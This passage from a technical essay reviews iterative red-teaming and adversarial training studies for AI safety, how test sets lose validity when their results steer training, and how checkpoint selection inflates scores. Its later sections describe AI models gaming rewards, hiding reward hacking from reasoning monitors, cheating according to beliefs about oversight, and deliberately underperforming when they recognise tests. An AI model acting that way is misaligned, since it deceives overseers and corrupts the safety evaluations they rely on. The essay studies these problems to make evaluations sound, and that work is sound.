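The format comes from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest in which some teams write programs to a specification, other teams look for flaws in them, and the first teams receive the bug reports. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a classifier that detects offensive messages. The researchers first trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid workers then wrote offensive messages that the classifier labeled safe, and the researchers retrained it on those messages. They did this three times,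 collecting 1,000 messages each time. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier.

The table gives F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms.

| Training data | Messages written to fool a classifier | Ordinary offensive messages | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
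| Wikipedia comments only | 0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Plus 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Plus 3,000 messages from three rounds of attack | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because workers could submit only messages it had missed. Training on attacks made models much better at handling further attacks from the same task, but slightly worse on everything else than training on ordinary data did.

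It is harder to tell what the later rounds added. The score on all attacks rose from 55.5 after the second round to 67.6 after the third, but the second classifier was bound to score zero on the third round's messages, because workers had chosen them to fool it. On attacks from the first two rounds, the third classifier did no better than the second. Dinan and colleagues also did not train a classifier on 3,000 attacks against the original version, so they could not compare three rounds with a single large round.

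The workers' scores are more informative. Workers could earn up to five points by fooling the classifier, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. When the researchers let them reply within a conversation, the average rose to 2.89. Workers could now write replies that were offensive only in context, and the classifier had been trained on single messages. Three rounds had made it more resistant to offensive single messages, but much of that gain did not carry over to conversations.

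*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) includes all the versions of the experiment needed for a fair comparison. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a given paragraph. Over 20 rounds, three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs. One group wrote without a model. Another tried to fool a model that never changed, which is close to a single large round. The third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

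For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate model. After that, more ordinary data helped little, while adversarial data kept improving the models. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a repeatedly updated model answered 84.4% of an expert-written test correctly and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It also beat the model trained on attacks against a fixed model, by a statistically significant margin. A newer model scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with the attacks on the updated one. For this newer model, updating the target between rounds therefore added 1.2 percentage points, close to the 1.5 points gained by switching from ordinary data to attacks on a fixed model.

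The datasets had equal numbers of sentences, but each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that the adversarial data was still better value because adding more ordinary data helped so little. A more serious limitation is that none of the three datasets improved accuracy on standard tests about other texts. The task also had nothing to do with safety. Still, this is the best direct evidence that repeated rounds can work better than a single large round, and it suggests that an advantage may not appear in a cycle of only three or four rounds.

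Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, studied rare but serious failures. At Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, they trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. They then ran three rounds, each with a different attack: examples written by hand, automatic paraphrases of those examples, and rewrites people made using a tool that suggested changes. Each time they added adversarial examples, they removed the same number of ordinary ones, so every classifier was trained on 166,210 examples.

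With the tool, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. But on ordinary stories, every version missed only two or three of 2,447 injuries, so a retest on ordinary inputs would have shown no benefit from the three rounds. When failures are this rare, the time a skilled attacker needs to find one is a much more sensitive measure than the failure rate.

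The contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the remaining faults were old ones that nobody had found rather than side effects of the repairs. The researchers still found more blatant failures than the contractors did, using different methods. Because each round brought a new kind of attack, the experiment can't separate the benefit of repetition from the benefit of variety.

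### Four automated rounds and a flattening curve

These classifiers only sorted text and were tiny by current standards. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) ran the loop on a model closer to today's chat models, a 65-billion-parameter language model at Meta. In each round, a second model, the attacker, wrote new prompts resembling those that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. The attacker was then trained on the successful attacks, and the target on the answers that were both safe and helpful.

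The table shows the percentage of answers that the safety reward model judged to be violations.

| Test | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own prompts | 31.4 | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Prompts from an Anthropic dataset | 26.7 | 15.1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 10.2 |

On the researchers' own set of 752 prompts, the first round produced 60% of the total improvement and the fourth only 4%. The fourth round reduced violations from 44 to 36, which could be due to chance.

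Ge and colleagues stopped at this point because the attacker was succeeding too rarely to supply enough training data. They suspected that further progress would need attacks from outside the loop, such as human red teaming. When the failure rate stops falling, the model may have few faults left, or the attacker may be unable to find the rest. Suppose a model fails on 30% of harmful requests, and the attacker can find the faults that cause 25 of those 30 percentage points. If each round repairs 60% of what the attacker can still find, the failure rate will fall from 30% to 15%, 9% and 6.6%, and eventually level off at 5%. A different attacker might quickly find the remaining faults.

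The same reward model chose the training data and scored the results, so the target model's scores could improve more than its safety did. When people judged the answers to the researchers' prompts, violations fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about 54%, compared with 85% under the reward model's scoring.

Ge and colleagues found that gains shrank over four rounds, but they did not train a version on the same amount of safety data from a single round, so one large round might have worked as well. Their starting model had no specific safety training. Current models start out much safer, so their first round may resemble the third or fourth in this study. The experiment also covered only single messages. *MTSA* (2025) later used several rounds of red teaming to improve multi-turn safety, with MART for comparison.

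### Amazon's tournaments

Amazon ran a competition that put attackers and defenders in separate organisations. According to *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025), five university teams built automated attackers and five built safe coding assistants. In each tournament, the attackers tested the assistants' safety through multi-turn conversations. Amazon built a baseline coding model for the competition and gave the teams annotated data they could use to improve their systems between tournaments.

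The tournament is closer to a joint testing cycle than the laboratory experiments are, because the attackers had their own methods and reasons to succeed. It is also harder to interpret, because both sides change between tournaments, and a defender may improve but still lose more often if the attackers improve faster. To measure progress, the organisers would have to keep a copy of each early attacker and defender and test them against later opponents. A tournament can rank five defending teams fairly, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best team improved through repetition or started with a better idea.

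### An automated loop with an acceptance rule

By October 2026, researchers had automated almost the whole cycle. In each round of *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, three automated methods first attack the current model, and the system collects the attacks that succeed. It then runs small trials that pair each source of attacks with different training methods, and shortlists up to two pairs. Finally, it trains the model on the full set of attacks, revises the training if the result is poor, and decides whether to accept an updated model. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, helps propose the revisions.

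An updated model $M$ has to meet three conditions:

$$\text{ASR}(M) < \text{ASR}(M_t), \qquad \text{BC}(M) \ge \text{BC}(M_0) - 3, \qquad \text{IF}(M) \ge \text{IF}(M_0) - 3$$

$M_t$ is the current model and $M_0$ is the model before the first round. BC is benign compliance, the percentage of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and IF is its accuracy in following instructions. An update must be safer than the current model and score no more than three percentage points below the original model on each of the other measures. The system keeps the passing update with the largest safety gain. If none passes, it keeps the current model and stops.

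Because the rule measures losses against the original model, the model can lose at most three points in total over three rounds, at least on the requests that the rule checks. If losses were measured against the previous round instead, the model could lose three points each round, or nine in total.

However, those checks use small samples. The system measures ASR on 128 requests and counts one more refusal of a harmful request as an improvement. An update that makes no real difference could pass this condition nearly half the time by luck. The system measures benign compliance on 50 requests, each worth two percentage points, so an update can pass with one additional refusal but not with two. When the current model fails on fewer than 5% of the usual requests, the system instead checks for improvement on 50 harder attacks and allows ASR on the usual requests to rise by up to two percentage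 points.

Zheng and colleagues ran the loop on four models. WildJailbreak, in the table, is a public collection of jailbreaks. The loop used requests from its training portion, and the final test used a separate portion. X-Teaming is an automated attack that adapts over several turns and was not used in the loop.

| Model | Accepted rounds | WildJailbreak ASR | X-Teaming ASR | Harmless requests answered in full |
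|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% |

The X-Teaming results are the most convincing because the models had not trained on that attack and the loop had not used it to choose between updates. The average attack success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%, and the models stayed nearly as helpful on harmless requests. However, Ministral lost about five points on a scientific reasoning test that the acceptance rule didn't include.

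GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and only a score of 5 out of 5 counted as a successful attack. Answers that contained explicitly prohibited content but didn't directly fulfil the request scored 4, so they counted as safe. GPT-4o also selected the attacks used for training. Ge and colleagues had addressed the problem of using one judge for both tasks by asking people to check, but Zheng and colleagues report no such check.

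### What the later rounds added

Zheng and colleagues don't report safety scores after each accepted round, so the table doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's improvement came from its second and third rounds. The only sign that the gains leveled off is that the loops stopped. The paper says they stopped because no candidate in the next round met the acceptance rule for any of the four models. The candidates may have been no safer, or the safer ones may have refused too many harmless requests or followed instructions badly. For DeepSeek, the explanation is also hard to reconcile with the paper's settings, which end a search after three rounds, because DeepSeek had already completed three.

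Safin-1 improved by 21 points on X-Teaming after a single accepted round, so a good part of the benefit can come from searching for the right training method within a round. The two rival methods in the paper can't take the place of a one-round version in the comparison, because one of them, MAGIC, also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, and the paper doesn't report giving the rivals the same amount of search. MAGIC matched ReSI's X-Teaming score on Qwen exactly.

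The paper does describe one round on Qwen in detail. A small trial with 1,022 examples brought the ASR on the harder attacks to 16%. The system then trained the model on 4,092 examples, after which the ASR was 26% and instruction following had fallen to 92%, six points below the original model. This version failed the rule, but the system used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, the ASR was 4% and instruction following was 96%, which was enough to pass. After 50 steps, the ASR had risen to 8%. Other settings changed along with the amount of data, and a test of only 50 attacks is noisy, but the results resemble those of the Nova 2 testers, who found an intermediate version slightly safer than a later one.

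*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, applies the loop to a model with removable parts that hold dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. Training updates the complete model, but the attacks and checks target the version without those parts, since that is the one for public release. The paper appears to report one round. The ASR on the harder attacks fell from 64% for the model that entered the loop to 14% afterward, but the share of harmless requests answered in full also fell, from 95.2% to 86.8%.

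That loss of 8.4 points far exceeds the three points ReSI's rule allows. The paper states the same rule but doesn't give its tolerance. The small set of requests used for checking may have missed the loss, or the update may have been compared with the older Safin-1, which answered only 88.4%. In either case, how well an acceptance rule protects against such losses depends on its test set and reference model. Both papers also include in their final results the harder attacks that helped select the updates, so the fall to 14% is weaker evidence than the X-Teaming figures.

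### What carries over to a cycle with an outside evaluator

Wallace and colleagues found an advantage in attacking an updated model, and this should apply to outside evaluators too. An evaluator who sends the same prompts to every checkpoint can compare them cleanly, but is working like the study group that attacked an unchanging model. An evaluator who also writes new attacks for each checkpoint can find the faults that remain. Evaluators can also record how long a failure takes to find, as Ziegler and colleagues did and as AISI has done for some jailbreaks.

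An outside evaluator is especially useful once further rounds bring little improvement. The rebound in Dinan and colleagues' experiment and the shortage of attacks in MART both suggest that, at that point, a new method of attack will achieve more than another round of the old one. A developer could then bring in a second evaluator or ask the first to change its techniques.

An acceptance rule would also carry over, and might work better with an outside evaluator. The developer and evaluator could agree on the measures and tolerances before the first round, and the evaluator could keep the test requests. Like any test of over-refusal, this one would need far more than 50 harmless requests, because small samples give imprecise estimates.

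The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over to commercial models. In the experiments, usually only the safety training changed, whereas a commercial model is also learning to code and reason, which can undo a safety fix. Experimental rounds were also quick to repeat. Wallace and colleagues completed each of their 20 rounds in about a day, while a developer may produce only a handful of major checkpoints before launch.

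Most importantly, the researchers trained directly on the successful attacks, whereas Amazon's training team never saw Chatterbox's prompts and wrote its own examples from a description of what had worked. A description gives the model less information, so each round may fix less, but the fixes might generalise better because the team can't copy the test. None of these experiments compared the two methods.

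## Keeping a test valid when its results steer training

Withholding the prompts, as Chatterbox did, stops a training team from copying the test. But the results can still shape the model in ways that make its later scores misleading.

Training on the test items themselves does the most obvious damage, because the model can learn to refuse exactly those prompts and nothing else.

Describing the failures to the developer can also distort the score. Suppose a test uses ten jailbreak techniques that make up half of all real attacks, and the model fails on 5% of attacks of every kind. The evaluator names the ten techniques, the training team writes its own examples of them, and the attack success rate on the test drops to 1%. Real attackers still succeed 3% of the time, because the other half of their attacks work as often as before. New prompts using the same ten techniques would also give 1%,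 so the evaluator can only detect the difference with techniques it has never described to the developer.

A developer can also use the scores to choose which checkpoint to release. The developer doesn't need to know the prompts or techniques to do this, and it can make a model look safer than it is even if the training team ignores every finding.

### Choosing the checkpoint with the best score

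Any score from a sample of prompts differs from the true rate by chance. For a true ASR of $p$ and $n$ independent prompts, the typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When the true attack success rate (ASR) is 5% and the test has 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the measured ASR is 0.7 percentage points. Suppose a developer has 12 equally safe checkpoints, all with that true ASR. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the 12 scores will on average be 1.63 standard errors below the truth, at about 3.9%. A developer who releases that checkpoint and publishes its score will, on average, report an improvement of more than a percentage point that doesn't exist.

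The errors are independent only if the evaluator draws new prompts for each checkpoint. If it reuses prompts, a set that happens to contain weak attacks will lower all 12 scores together, so one checkpoint is less likely to score well below the others by chance. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected lowest score is $p - 1.63 \times \text{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$.

| Correlation between the checkpoints' errors | Expected lowest score of 12 |
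|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.2% |
| 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 5.0% |

Reusing prompts therefore makes comparisons between checkpoints more reliable, but it doesn't remove the error they share. At a correlation of 0.9, this error is typically about 0.65 points, and comparing the checkpoints with each other can't reveal it. To deal with both this error and any luck that helped a checkpoint get chosen, the evaluator can test the chosen checkpoint once more on 1,000 new prompts. The new score will be right on average.

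Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied this effect on public leaderboards, where a company may privately test many versions of a model and submit only the best. They used 27 versions as a reference point because Meta had tested that many versions of Llama 4 before one release. In their scenarios, picking the best of 27 related versions required as large a lead over a rival as picking the best of 5 to 19 unrelated versions, depending on how similar the related versions were.

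That similarity is easy to overestimate. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the test questions, but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a set of 1,319 maths questions and a set of 14,042 questions on many subjects. The maths questions produced 91% of the score's random variation, and the models' errors were much less alike on them.

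A safety evaluator can run into the same problem. Suppose it runs 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about biological weapons, then averages the two rates. If the rates are similar, the 100 biological weapons prompts will produce about 90% of the random variation in the average, so a checkpoint may have the best average only because of chance results on those prompts.

A small lead can be doubtful even before correcting for selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one model ranked just above another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even without that correction. Developers who compare neighbouring checkpoints often face gaps just as small.

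Yang and Chen's correction also assumes that the developer did not create any of the versions in response to earlier scores, but in a joint testing cycle the developer uses those scores to make new versions.

### When each result shapes the next model

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how badly a held-out set can mislead an analyst who reuses it in this adaptive way. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time.

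The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data, checked each one against the held-out data, and kept those whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set. The standard error for 10,000 examples is only half a percentage point, so chance in a single test could not explain a score 13 points above 50%. The analyst had never trained on the held-out examples, but each check had revealed a little about them, and the classifier combined that information.

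Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits what each check reveals. It compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget is used up. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% score.

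An evaluator could adapt this for a joint testing cycle. The developer would report the ASR from its own tests of each checkpoint, and the evaluator would only confirm it unless the held-out prompts gave a clearly different result.

The guarantee covers $m$ questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the truth as long as fewer than $B$ questions have involved overfitting to the training data. The number of held-out items this requires is

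$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\right)}\right\}$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so asking many more of them adds little to the number of items needed. Overfitting adds more, because the number of items needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the budget.

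The constant factor is very large, however. The theorem's conditions require about 4.2 million items for 12 questions, with an error of at most five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the theorem's settings are not meant for direct use, and their simulation worked with far looser ones. For a safety evaluator, the theorem is useful mainly as a reason to reveal less, rather than as a way to calculate how large a test should be.

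Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, address the same problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see a score each time. Their method, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if the entry beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. For $k$ entries and $n$ test items, the error in the best score is at most

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

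with high probability. They also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. An ordinary leaderboard that reports every score precisely does much worse in the worst case. A team can submit random answers, keep the sets that scored well and combine them by majority vote, which produces an error of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 4,000 test items, going from 10 entries to 1,000 makes this error ten times as large, while the Ladder's bound rises by only about 13%.

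If a new checkpoint is less safe than the last, the Ladder returns the old score, so the developer doesn't learn about the regression. The Nova 2 tests were useful partly because they could show such regressions between versions. An evaluator would therefore need a separate set of prompts to look for them, and could reserve the Ladder for the set that produces the official score.

### How much can twelve short reports give away?

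A third approach, also from Dwork and colleagues, is to count the bits of information the evaluator releases. Suppose the evaluator sends 12 reports during a project, and each one names only the weakest of 16 risk areas. Choosing one of 16 takes four bits, so the reports contain 48 bits. The 1,000 prompts used to produce them, at a few hundred characters each, contain hundreds of thousands of bits.

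With 48 bits, the developer can receive at most $2^{48}$ different sequences of reports. For each sequence, the developer would build some final model, and the test could be badly wrong about that model with some small probability. Even if the developer reacts to the reports in the worst possible way, the total probability of a misleading result is at most $2^{48}$ times the probability for a single model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its true value, turns this into a margin of error at 95% confidence:

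$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{48\ln 2 + \ln 40}{2 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 13.6 \text{ percentage points}$$

Without the reports, the same inequality gives a margin of 4.3 points. The reports reveal only a tiny fraction of the test, but they more than triple the guaranteed margin, so a measured ASR of 5% would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 19%.

Part of this margin comes from the inequality, which doesn't account for rare failures varying less from sample to sample than common ones. A sharper calculation for a measured ASR of 5% puts the upper limit at about 13%, which is still too high to be reassuring. The evaluator would need about 20,500 prompts to bring the Hoeffding margin down to three percentage points.

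Real findings are also longer than four bits. A one-page summary could contain 1,000 bits, and the guaranteed margin for 1,000 prompts would then be about 59 points, too wide to be useful. The Nova 2 scores could still be meaningful despite Chatterbox's summaries, because the calculation assumes that every bit helps the developer exploit accidents in the choice of prompts. Most of a good summary instead describes real weaknesses that would also show up on other prompts, and fixing those makes the model safer as well as improving the score.

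The guarantee is also limited to the population from which the evaluator drew its prompts. If those prompts use only ten techniques among them, even a perfect guarantee does not extend to an eleventh.

### How often this happens in practice

Overfitting in practice can be far milder than the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. About 200 teams made 1,785 valid entries, and Kaggle scored each one on 3,600 public test items and 8,400 private ones that it used only for the final ranking. Overfitting would have made the public scores better than the private ones. For the leading 50 entries, the public scores were, if anything, slightly worse, a difference within the range expected from chance.

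Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that a team behaves as if the Ladder were in place when it uses the test only to check whether its latest entry clearly beats its previous best, even if it can see every score. Kaggle's rules probably helped too, since teams gained nothing lasting by exploiting the public items. But this was only one contest, and Blum and Hardt also mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores.

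*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that should win a model about 64% of votes against its rival. The researchers then entered several versions on the real leaderboard and found that a company could gain an advantage even when the versions were identical.

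The main difference is that Kaggle discarded the public scores and ranked teams on data they had not been able to test against, while the Arena published the same scores that companies had used to pick their models. A developer in a joint testing cycle can safely choose a checkpoint by its score, as long as the published score comes from prompts that weren't used to choose it.

### Withholding prompts or sharing them

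Chatterbox withheld its prompts from Amazon, while the US and UK institutes reported their attacks in detail. Both policies make sense because the evaluators were measuring different things.

An ASR is an estimate from a sample of prompts, and it is no longer useful once the developer has trained on that sample. Chatterbox had a good reason to keep its prompts secret, because it wanted to compare successive versions on a fixed set. A testing company also has a commercial reason, since other customers will pay for the same prompts.

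AISI was searching for universal jailbreaks. A working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whether or not the developer has read the report. The evaluator loses little by sharing it if the next search starts afresh. OpenAI's engineers also needed the details. If AISI had told them only that harmful text could sometimes bypass moderation, they might have had to search the whole product for the faulty configuration.

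A training team that sees only a description of an attack may misdiagnose the cause, while one that sees the attack itself may block only that attack, as probably happened with some of the fixes for GPT-5.6.

Which policy is better depends partly on how much work it takes to replace a test item. If a skilled tester needs a week to write a good multi-turn attack, the evaluator loses a lot by sharing it. The evaluator loses much less if software can write thousands of new attacks overnight, as long as they aren't just rewordings of the old ones. The severity of the flaw also matters. If it could give someone real help with a biological weapon, the developer should get the full details at once, even if this ruins the test item.

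### Splitting the test set

An evaluator can combine the two policies by sharing some prompts and hiding the rest, much as Kaggle did. Suppose it shares 300 of its 1,000 prompts, and after the next round of training the ASR is 2% on the shared prompts and 5% on the hidden ones. The standard error of this three-point gap is about 1.2 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has probably overfitted to the prompts it saw. A one-point gap would be too small to interpret.

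The evaluator has to split the prompts at random before it tests the model. If it ran all 1,000 first and shared the ones that succeeded, which are the most useful for repairs, the hidden set would contain only prompts the model had already refused, and the model would score well on it whatever the developer did next.

If the evaluator divides the prompts for each technique between the two sets, the hidden set can show whether the model merely memorised particular wordings. But to find out whether the repair helps against unfamiliar attacks, the evaluator has to keep some techniques entirely hidden. Close variants of a prompt should always stay in the same set, or the developer will in effect have trained on the hidden set.

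Hidden prompts also gradually become less valid as a test if the developer receives a new score on them after every round. A cautious evaluator would therefore keep another set to use only once, on the finished model, for the published score. This requires more prompts. With 400 in the final set and a true ASR of 5%, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the full 1,000.

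### Can both sides keep their secrets?

A hidden test set is useful only if it stays hidden during testing. When the model runs on the developer's servers, as it usually does, the developer can record every prompt. If the evaluator runs the model itself, it needs the weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that neither current practice nor existing proposals adequately protect the privacy of both sides, and that evaluators' privacy has been especially neglected. The Nova 2 project fits this description because the weights stayed at Amazon, but it was unclear whether Amazon could log the prompts.

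The simplest protection is a contract that forbids the developer from recording or reading the test traffic. It costs little, but the evaluator can't easily tell whether the developer is complying. A stronger option is to run the test in a sealed computing environment that holds both the model and the prompts. Neither side can inspect the other's material, and the environment releases only the results both sides have agreed to release.

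Strict privacy would hinder joint analysis, though. To work out why a model failed, people usually have to read the prompt alongside the answer, which they can't do if a sealed environment releases only the attack success rate (ASR). Such an environment would suit the final measurement better than the earlier rounds, when both sides want to learn how to improve the model.

Better privacy would also make it harder for a developer to give the evaluator special treatment. A developer that can identify the evaluator's requests could send them to a more cautious version of the product. None of the published accounts suggests that Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but outsiders who see a good score can't rule it out.

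### When a fix hides the fault

All these precautions protect the test prompts, but they don't help if training removes the sign the evaluator uses to recognise a failure without fixing the failure itself.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example about reward hacking from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning. Under such pressure, a model may stop writing about its shortcuts.

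During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To combine these percentages, which measure different things, suppose the model made 100 hacks in a given number of tasks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in hacking, the model made 126 hacks in the same number of tasks by the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

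In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, these words stayed about as frequent, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to full-scale training.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already warned about this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They found that a second model could detect reward hacking far better by reading a model's reasoning than by looking only at its actions and answers. The monitor could even be weaker than the model it watched. Written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence, which gives developers a strong reason not to train against what it reveals.

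A model can also learn to hide its hacking even when training doesn't penalise it for writing about the hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models, some of which included a KL penalty, a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. With the penalty, the models learned to hack while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original models would have written, and so incurred a smaller penalty.

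In a joint testing cycle, training on an accurate finding could make the next test misleading. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model sometimes plans to deceive users, and gives examples from the model's reasoning. If the developer trains the model not to write such plans, the next test of the reasoning will look better whether or not the deception has stopped. The evaluator needs to check the fix with a measure the developer did not train on, such as whether the model's statements to users were true.

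The same applies to refusals. If a developer has trained a model to begin its answers to dangerous questions with an apology, a judge that looks for apologies will mark the model as safe. A person who reads the full answers may find that the model still gave dangerous instructions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Repeated rounds of testing and training could unintentionally make this worse. Test prompts often have features that ordinary messages lack, such as an unusually explicit request or an elaborate fictional setting. If safety training uses many such prompts, the model may learn to be careful when a message looks like a test. Holding back part of the test set won't reveal this, because the held-back prompts look like tests too.

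Evidence that models take account of how they are being assessed comes mainly from research on cheating. *why do models task game*, a study posted on the Alignment Forum, finds that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it expected points for partial success. The study finds that neither a crude habit nor a mistaken attempt to follow instructions is enough to explain the model's cheating.

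This evidence concerns cheating on tasks, not refusing harmful requests, and a model can respond to what it is told about a grader without being able to recognise a disguised test. Still, the evidence makes it risky to assume that a model will behave the same way when it appears that nobody is checking. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Deliberate underperformance would make those risks look smaller than they are.

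An evaluator can look for this effect by writing each request in two versions, one that resembles a typical safety test and one that resembles an ordinary user's message. Suppose the model breaks its rules on 2% of 1,000 test-like requests and on 6% of the 1,000 ordinary-looking versions. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the model recognised the tests, since the harm may be harder to spot in ordinary wording. Either way, the 6% rate is the better guide to how the model will behave with users.

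## How repeated rounds improve the tests

If an evaluator finds that a model behaves worse when a request doesn't look like a test, they can rewrite the prompts for the next round to look less like a test. As the model changes, evaluators may need to change three parts of the test: the items (the prompts or conversations), the judge that marks the answers, and the scoring rules, which define what a failure is and how to count it.

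In its guidance *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. Anthropic also uses such tests to choose the focus of the next round of safety training, so an outdated test can lead to training on the wrong problem.

### When every version passes an item

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, and after three rounds no checkpoint fails on 600 of them. Those 600 cost as much to run as the others but no longer help distinguish between checkpoints.

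OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that recent models did so well on the company's standard test for disallowed content that it no longer showed further progress. OpenAI therefore built a harder set, Production Benchmarks, from longer conversations that better resemble real use, and published results on both sets. The two gpt-oss models generally scored within one or two points of an earlier model, o4-mini, on the old set, but tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on the new one.

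Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can help an evaluator choose which items to keep. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to the answers of 192 language models on eight public safety tests. The method estimates the chance that a model passes an item as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability (here, roughly, how safely it behaves), $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The information an item gives about a model is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. If two items have the same $a$, one that a model passes half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it passes 98% of the time.

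Three underlying traits explained 77% of the variation between the models' abilities, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could estimate each trait with only 25 well-chosen items. An evaluator could run a short test like this on every checkpoint and save the full test for major ones. But successive checkpoints of one model differ much less than 192 separate models do, so a 25-item test may miss the small changes that matter between rounds, and it will miss most rare failures.

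Solved items still help catch regressions, so the evaluator can keep a sample of them and run it less often. But removing solved items from the score makes the model look worse. If a checkpoint fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, its attack success rate (ASR) is 5%. Without the 600 solved prompts, the same 50 failures give an ASR of 12.5%.

### How judge errors hide progress

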